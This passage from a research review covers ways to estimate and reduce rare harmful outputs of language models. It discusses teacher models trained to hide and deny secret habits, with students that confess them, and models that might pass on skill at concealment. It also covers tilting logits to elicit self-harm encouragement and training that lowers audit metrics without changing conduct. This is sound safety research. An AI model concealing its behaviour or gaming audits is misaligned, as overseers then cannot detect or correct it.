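The students' figures are the highest rates reached at any point in training, which favours the students. But when Prasanna and colleagues repeated the procedure with a teacher that had no secret habit, the highest rate was at most 1.5% for 12 of the 14 habits. It was 16.5% for the other two, mostly because the direct question leads even an untrained student to invent goals that resemble those two habits. The students' confessions also helped an auditor model that didn't know what to look for. Given three answers to the direct question, it identified at least the topic of the habit in 78% of attempts with students and 38% with teachers.

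This is relevant to rare behaviour because, as in subliminal learning, a habit can pass to a student through outputs that don't show it. One teacher became more and more cheerful during a conversation, which no single reply can show. Its student still described this habit in over 80% of answers to the direct question. In a separate test using sampled text, removing every training example that openly showed a habit did not significantly change how often students described it. But students described habits less often if they rarely appeared in the teacher's answers, so the method may be weakest for the rarest behaviour.

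The method's success also depends on the student. A Llama model with eight billion parameters confessed in only 18% of answers to the direct question, a lower rate than the teachers' own. Prasanna and colleagues therefore suggest using an earlier version of the suspect model as the student, but an outside auditor usually can't obtain one. The teachers had also been trained to deny their habits and had not worked out for themselves how to pass an audit. A more capable model might pass on its skill at concealment too, so a student's failure to confess would be weak evidence that such a model has no hidden habits.

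### Tilting the logits to find examples

An auditor who wants to understand a failure needs examples as well as a probability. *BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) adds a way to find such examples to BLOOM, an automated system in which one model holds conversations with another and scores its behaviour. At each step, the method combines the tested model's next-token distribution with the distribution the same model produces when instructed to show the unwanted behaviour. The combination favours tokens that are probable under both, and the system discards tokens that the model would almost never choose without those instructions. This requires access to the full next-token distribution but not the weights.

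Tilting, combined with a second technique that revises the auditor's messages after each round, improved on the original system in 30 of 32 combinations of model and behaviour. For encouragement of self-harm in Qwen3.5-4B, a judge's average score rose from 51% to 100%. These scores measure how strongly the conversations showed the behaviour, not how often the model would show it with real users. Skapars and Manino found that ordinary sampling eventually reached the same scores, but needed far more attempts. Tilting therefore finds behaviour that the unmodified model does produce, but the estimators are still needed to estimate how often.

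### Objections and replies

The most basic objection to Wu and Hilton's methods is that they estimate the probability of one token, which can miss the same harmful behaviour expressed in other words. A model that never puts "vinegar" first may still recommend ammonia. Jones and colleagues' main experiments have a similar gap because they look for a specific sentence, so they miss a harmful answer that reverses the order of "bleach" and "vinegar". The researchers therefore repeated the forecast with Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 to 500 full answers per prompt and counting any that contained a key word. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.17 on average, and they correctly predicted whether it would exceed one half 75% of the time. This is encouraging, but the count may include warnings, which can also contain a key word.

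*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) extends rare-event sampling to whole completions, but describes the field as "still in its infancy". Its method has to generate full texts repeatedly, whereas the staged estimator works on stored activations. At present, an auditor has to use more compute to estimate something closer to the actual harm than the staged estimator's narrow target.

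Answer probabilities are also harder to audit when a model reasons in writing before it answers, because the probabilities after one line of reasoning can differ greatly from the model's overall behaviour. If one line of reasoning in 1,000 ends in a decision to comply with a harmful request, an auditor who looks at a typical one will miss almost all of the risk. The auditor therefore needs to average over many lines of reasoning, and the rare event to estimate becomes the decision to comply. Forecasts based on sampled answers can be made this way without changing the method, but each sample takes much more compute.

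The first token can be a weak guide even when the model doesn't reason before answering. Park and colleagues tested how well their comparison of refusal and compliance words distinguishes successful jailbreaks from failed ones. Measured before the first token of the answer, it ranked a random successful attempt above a random failed one 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. Averaged over the whole answer, it did so 79% of the time.

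The hardest objection to answer is that a developer could train a model to produce good numbers without changing its conduct. Wu and Hilton suggest training a model to lower the estimated probability of a bad output, which would give a training signal even when nobody has found a prompt that triggers it. But training can also exploit an estimator's errors. In the QLD example, suppose the two conditions for "vinegar" always occurred together, on one in 10,000 prompts. The true probability would be one in 10,000, but QLD would still estimate about one in 100 million. Training the model to lower that estimate would reward such an arrangement.

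Training has similarly reduced confessions without removing the habits they concern. Prasanna and colleagues also studied models trained to deny their secret habits by a different method, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, which learns from answers labelled good or bad. These models admitted their habits in only 0.3% of answers to the direct question (their students did so in 7%), yet they still showed the habits in ordinary chats, sometimes incoherently. Prasanna and colleagues think that the training probably damaged the models' knowledge of their own habits.

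This objection applies more to proxies for harmful behaviour than to the behaviour itself. If a developer lowered the total probability of harmful responses across the prompts that users send, the model's behaviour would by definition have improved. An auditor can make proxies harder to exploit by choosing the prompts, wordings and judge after training ends and keeping them from the developer. Parulekar and Liu recommend combining estimates from activations with tests on real inputs, because a model can look safe under one method's assumptions and fail under another's.

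## Training methods that change what a model gives to unwanted answers

A developer who wants a model to give less probability to harmful answers can drop them from the training loss, penalise them, train towards a different distribution, copy a safer model or block them when the model generates text. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, offer a way to compare the methods that use a loss. For cross-entropy, the slope with respect to a token's logit is the token's probability minus its target. Rearranging this gives an implied target for any other loss:

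implied target = current probability − slope of the loss with respect to the logit

Suppose a training text continues the bleach prompt with "vinegar", which the developer has marked as unwanted. For the first model, which gives "vinegar" a probability of 0.005, the implied targets are as follows.

| Loss at this position | "vinegar" | "water" | Other three words together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 1 | 0 | 0 |
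| Masked (no loss) | 0.005 | 0.900 | 0.095 |
| Unlikelihood loss | 0 | 0.905 | 0.095 |
| Gradient ascent | −0.99 | 1.80 | 0.19 |
| Push towards an even distribution | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

With a masked loss, the target is whatever the model already predicts, so this position has no effect on training. With the unlikelihood loss, the target is the model's own distribution with "vinegar" removed and the rest scaled up. Gradient ascent has a target that no distribution can match, so it never converges. Training toward an even distribution raises the probability of "vinegar" here only because there are five tokens. In a vocabulary of 100,000, an even share would be 0.00001, so the method would lower the probabilities of both "vinegar" and "water".

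### Masking or penalising toxic text

Masking can lower an unwanted token's probability even though it adds no downward push. In the earlier example, the bleach prompt occurs 1,000 times in the training data and is followed by "vinegar" five times. If the developer masks those five examples, nothing pushes "vinegar" up, and each of the other 995 pushes it down with a strength equal to its current probability. Applying the unlikelihood loss to the five examples would add five pushes of the same strength, which would increase the total downward push by only 0.5%. The two methods therefore differ mainly in contexts where the unwanted token is the usual continuation, such as the middle of an insult.

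*Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on toxic text. Developers often filter such text out, but a model trained without it may fail to recognise it. Wang and colleagues left the toxic words in the model's context and changed only the loss on them. The model was still trained to predict the harmless words that followed, which encouraged it to learn what the toxic words meant.

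The researchers used OLMo 1B, an open model with about one billion parameters whose training data had already been filtered for toxicity. Starting from a checkpoint near the end of pretraining, they repeated the last four billion tokens of training, with some documents replaced by toxic Reddit posts. The posts contained 212 million tokens, about 5% of the total. A classifier sorted their sentences into harmless (97 million tokens), possibly toxic (81 million) and definitely toxic (34 million).

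The masked version had no loss on either toxic group. The unlikelihood version penalised only the definitely toxic sentences. It trained normally on the possibly toxic ones, because penalising them slightly damaged the model. For comparison, Wang and colleagues trained one model normally on all the posts and another on only the harmless sentences.

They measured toxicity by automatically scoring each model's continuations of 2,000 prompts. They measured recognition by training linear probes on the models' hidden states to tell toxic comments from harmless ones. The model trained normally on all the posts wrote the most toxic text. The original OLMo wrote the least but was worst at recognition, and training it on harmless Reddit sentences did not improve its recognition. Both new methods led to better recognition and much less toxic writing than normal training on the same posts. They also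 kept the best balance between recognition and low toxicity after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests.

These tests scored whole continuations, but only greedy ones, so they don't measure rarer toxic text. The probes also don't show that the model uses the information when it answers.

The unlikelihood version predicted harmless Reddit posts less well than the masking version, with a perplexity of 17.91 against 17.14, a difference of 0.044 nats per token. Normal training on all the posts gave 17.41, and the original model, which had no added Reddit text, had 18.78. On the ordinary pretraining data, every version had a perplexity of 10.82 or 10.83. Wang and colleagues suggest that the penalty moved the model away from Reddit's style in general. The labels probably contributed, because they covered whole sentences, so the loss also penalised ordinary words such as "you"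 and "are" when they appeared in an insult.

### Removing the words from the context as well

Leaving the unwanted words visible is a disadvantage if the aim is for a model to lack some knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared masking with removal, which also replaces each unwanted token with a placeholder. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters from scratch, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

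They then fine-tuned the largest models on medical text until each predicted it as well as an unfiltered model. Their baseline was representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which pushes a trained model's internal activations on unwanted text towards a random direction. Compared with the RMU model, the masked model needed three times as many tokens to relearn medicine and the removal model needed 13 times as many.

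Removal also made it easier to teach refusals. After training to refuse medical questions, the 1.8-billion-parameter removal model refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, while the masked model refused slightly less often than the unfiltered one. A judge model scored the full written answers. Rathi and Radford think the removal model only had to separate words it had trained on from words it hadn't. That shortcut wouldn't work for toxicity, where familiar words become offensive in context, so their result is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that exposure helps a model recognize toxicity.

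### Gradient ascent during pretraining

Gradient ascent can work well alongside ordinary pretraining, even though it has the least sensible target in the table. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters, again with medicine as the unwanted subject. They filtered out the most medical documents, which held 20% of the tokens. After every 50 steps of ordinary training on the rest, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical quarter of the removed text.

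The table shows how many tokens of medical text it took to bring each model to the unfiltered model's loss on such text.

| Parameters | Filtering only | Filtering and gradient ascent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 390,000 | 3.05 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 470,000 | 4.07 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 1,580,000 | 13.53 |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 2,090,000 | 20.36 |

The largest model's loss on general text was only 0.01 higher than the unfiltered model's. At the same size, Rathi and Radford's token removal needed 230,000 tokens, about twice as many as document filtering. But their own figures for 1.8 billion parameters imply about nine times as many. The benefit of removal evidently depends on the model and the filter.

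Glarou and Jaggi compared gradient ascent with six other losses at the smallest size. Some of the six pushed the model towards an even distribution, and one trained it to copy a small model trained on the filtered text. Gradient ascent gave the best trade-off between slow relearning and low loss on general text. They tentatively suggest that ordinary training continues to support useful predictions, so the penalty doesn't need to specify what should replace the medical ones. That would also limit the damage from the squeezing effect.

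However, 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of what the largest model trained on, so anyone with the weights and a modest budget could undo the suppression. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model once and measured the loss on fixed texts and correct exam answers. They did not sample continuations, so they did not measure how much probability the models gave to medical answers the models would generate themselves.

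### An allowed set

The implied targets so far concern one unwanted token, but a developer may want to control the total probability of everything outside an allowed set S. Cross-entropy already contains a term for this total, −ln p(S), by Kim's identity. The term equals the unlikelihood loss that Zhang applied to a group of forbidden tokens. Ordinary training gives this term a weight of one. A larger weight would penalise the forbidden set more strongly, but Kim's constraint-aware training sets the weight to zero.

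Kim's reason for constraint-aware training is efficiency. When a model writes computer code, a separate program can block every invalid token before the system picks one, so the model doesn't need to learn which tokens are invalid. In Kim's test with variable names, constraint-aware training came within 0.0004 nats of the lowest possible loss with a hidden state of 11 numbers. Ordinary training was much further from that loss even with 64. The models had four layers and predicted single tokens in an artificial language.

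This method would leave the model's safety dependent on the filter. If S excluded only "vinegar", a model that gave "vinegar" 0.50 and kept the other four words in the same proportions would have the same loss as the first bleach model, 0.100. Anyone who ran the model without the filter would get the poisonous advice half the time.

Harm also has no equivalent of the filter. A program can check whether the code so far has declared a variable without knowing what comes next. Whether "vinegar" is harmful depends on the words that follow, because it can begin either bad advice or a warning. Kim also assumes that the training data never break the rules, but a large collection of web text will contain some dangerous advice.

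### Choosing where the rest of the probability goes

Instead of forbidding tokens, a developer can write down the whole target. Xie and colleagues express it as

target = γ × (all probability on the label) + (1 − γ) × (a chosen distribution)

where γ, between 0 and 1, is the trust placed in the label. Ordinary fine-tuning sets γ to 1. Label smoothing uses an even distribution for the second part, and distillation uses a teacher's.

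In their own method, γ is the probability the model already gives to the label. The second part combines the model's probabilities with a teacher's by raising each to a power, multiplying them and rescaling the results. They fine-tuned seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on mathematical or medical problems and averaged accuracy over 16 sampled answers per question. One 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 38.1% on mathematics, compared with 16.7% after ordinary fine-tuning and 30.8% after distillation. On medical questions the gain over ordinary fine-tuning was sometimes tiny, as with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model (47.7% against 47.4%). None of the tests concerned harmful answers.

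The rule for γ would need changing before anyone used it for safety. Suppose the label is "vinegar", the model gives it a probability of 0.005, and the second part of the target is the model's own distribution. The target for "vinegar" is then 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.005, or about 0.01, so training would still raise the harmful label's probability. The rule also gives little weight to a good refusal if the model rarely produces one, although that is where training is most needed. A safer design would set γ to zero for harmful labels and high for wanted refusals, but someone would have to identify both.

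The target also depends on the teacher. In the bleach example, if the model gives "vinegar" a probability of 0.06 and the teacher gives it 0.005, an equal compromise between them gives it about 0.018. The teacher must therefore be safe in the answers it doesn't choose as well as in those it does.

### Copying a teacher after unlearning

One way to get such a teacher is to suppress an unwanted ability in a trained model. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) showed that suppression alone is not enough, because the model can quickly regain the ability when fine-tuned. The team trained one 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, and another on English only. They then trained the first to match the second's output probabilities until the KL divergence between them was close to zero. When both were fine-tuned on Korean, the first still learned it much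 faster than the second. A third model, trained from random weights to match the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

Two models can therefore assign almost the same probability to every answer, including the wrong ones, and still differ in what a little fine-tuning brings back. An audit of output probabilities alone would not detect this difference.

In practice, a developer doesn't have an English-only model to copy, so Lee and colleagues used a model that had been through ordinary unlearning instead. One method combined gradient ascent on Korean with normal training on English. This raised the loss on Korean from 3.5 to 35.1 nats per token, a typical probability of about one in two quadrillion for the correct token. Another method, which pushed the model's predictions on Korean towards an even distribution, raised the loss to 12.4, close to the loss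 from an even choice among the whole vocabulary. The loss on English rose by less than 0.15 in both cases. Both models seemed to have forgotten Korean, but they relearned it quickly.

Lee and colleagues then distilled each suppressed model into a student with random starting weights, using the original English and Korean texts. They fine-tuned the students on up to eight million tokens of Korean at ten different learning rates and counted the best result at each point in the fine-tuning. The students relearned Korean much more slowly than their teachers, and some were nearly as slow as a model that had never seen Korean. Results were broadly similar for a 300-million-parameter model that was meant to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division. The Korean tests measured loss on existing text, while the arithmetic tests scored answers to problems.

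Training a student from scratch is expensive. A cheaper version starts the student from a damaged copy of the suppressed model:

student's weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + αβ × random weights

A larger α does more damage, so the student needs more distillation to recover but is harder to retrain on the removed ability. The constant β sets the size of the random part and matters less. At the strongest settings, the method matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. A commenter on the LessWrong post *distillation robustifies unlearning* objected that reaching even half of that resistance takes about 30% of the compute for full retraining.

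The method did less well on Gemma-2-2B, an existing model with about two billion parameters. Lee and colleagues tried to remove knowledge related to biological weapons and hacking, and tested the model with multiple-choice questions. Relearning became slower, but accuracy on general questions fell by about five percentage points, a trade-off similar to that of other methods. With stronger damage (α = 0.6), general accuracy fell from 55% to 25%, the same as guessing among four options. Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little distillation, since they used 300 million tokens for a model originally trained on two trillion.

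### Hidden traits and fresh students

These results seem hard to reconcile with subliminal learning, in which a student picks up traits from outputs that don't show them. *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, an essay by a co-author, offers the explanation that hidden traits pass only between models that started from the same weights, so a fresh student wouldn't pick them up. The essay also suggests that distilling a deceptive model into a fresh student would make an honest model more likely.

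Later evidence weakens this explanation. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that base models can pass on traits even when they differ in starting weights, training data, size or architecture. This is much broader evidence than Madl's single case of transfer between separately trained models.

A better explanation may be that unlearning had changed the outputs the students copied. The owl teacher still preferred owls when it generated its numbers, whereas the suppressed teachers could no longer predict the Korean text used for distillation. The arithmetic results fit this explanation. The RMU teacher still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems, compared with 1.3% for the teacher pushed towards an even distribution, and the RMU teacher's student was less resistant to relearning.

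A teacher's probabilities can also reveal unwanted knowledge on harmless text. In the LessWrong discussion, a co-author imagines a company with data centres in two places, one of them secret. A developer removes every sentence about the secret site but keeps one that names the public site. A teacher that has learned both locations gives each a high probability at that point in the sentence, so the student learns the secret from a sentence that doesn't contain it. In a preliminary test on simple stories, filtering the distillation data failed in this way, though it worked for separating English from Korean.

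Filtering the teacher's probabilities as well may not be enough. Dubiński and colleagues deleted digits and task-related words from the teacher's top 32 tokens, but a 35-billion-parameter student still learned part of a numerical skill. Distillation after unlearning therefore depends on how thoroughly the developer has changed the teacher's outputs. A relearning test covers only the ability the developer chose to remove, so it could easily miss other traits the student acquired.

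### Exact zeros

All of these training methods keep softmax, but other output functions can give a token a probability of exactly zero. One of them, sparsemax, subtracts a threshold from every logit and replaces negative results with zero:

p(token) = max(logit − τ, 0)

where τ is the threshold that makes the probabilities sum to one. With the logits of the first bleach model, τ is 4.19, so "water" gets all the probability. If we divide the logits by 4 first, "water" gets 0.84, "ice" gets 0.16, and the other three words get exactly zero. The function removes the harmless "sand" and "gravel" along with "vinegar", because it depends only on the logits. It also requires a different training loss, since cross-entropy would be infinite whenever a text contained a word with probability zero.

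Cut-offs during sampling have a similar effect without any retraining. They make some harmful answers impossible, since an answer can't appear if any of its tokens falls outside the cut-off. But a top-p threshold removes "vinegar" only where it is improbable. If another wording of the question raised its probability to 0.30, it would probably survive, and rescaling would make it slightly more likely. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording can have even larger effects. The harmful answers that Nguyen and colleagues collected had all passed a cut-off.

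Even if a word were completely banned, a model could still express its meaning. A model that can't produce the token "vinegar" could start with "white", write "acetic acid" or spell the word in smaller pieces. Wang and colleagues' second experiment shows how easily a model can state a fact without using a particular word. They fine-tuned OLMo 1B on facts about invented authors and treated the authors' names as unwanted tokens. They asked the model questions about these authors, checked the answers for names and had GPT-4o judge whether the answers were right.

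| Training | Answers containing a name (%) | Fully correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5 | 3.5 |
| Ordinary | 34.3 | 28.2 |
| Names masked | 4.1 | 20.8 |
| Unlikelihood loss on names | 1.5 | 22.3 |

The untrained model mostly copied names from the questions. After training with either method, the models rarely used a name but still gave about three-quarters as many fully correct answers as the ordinary model, often by writing "he" or "she" instead. Wang and colleagues wanted this result because a similar method might let a model learn from copyrighted text without reproducing it. If the unwanted content were a dangerous procedure, the method would fail because the model could still describe the procedure in other words.

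### Marking harmful text

A developer can also train the model to signal when its text is harmful, while leaving most of the distribution alone. In *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025) inserted a new warning token at a random position in harmful answers and trained the model to predict it there and at earlier positions. Two KL penalties, one on the harmful text after the token and one on harmless conversations, kept the model's other predictions close to those of the original model.

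The company running the model checks the warning token's probability at every step. If that probability exceeds a threshold of 0.001 or 0.01, depending on the model, the company treats the answer as harmful, even if the token never appears in the text. The token can appear anywhere in an answer, so the model can base the warning on what it has written so far rather than on a single word.

Xhonneux and colleagues tested whole answers from three open models with about three to seven billion parameters. They report that the method detected harmful answers even when an attacker wrote the opening words of the answer or sampled up to 16 times. The method doesn't lower the probability the model gives to harmful answers. It also protects only users of a service that checks for the warning, because someone with the model's weights could ignore it and use the answer.
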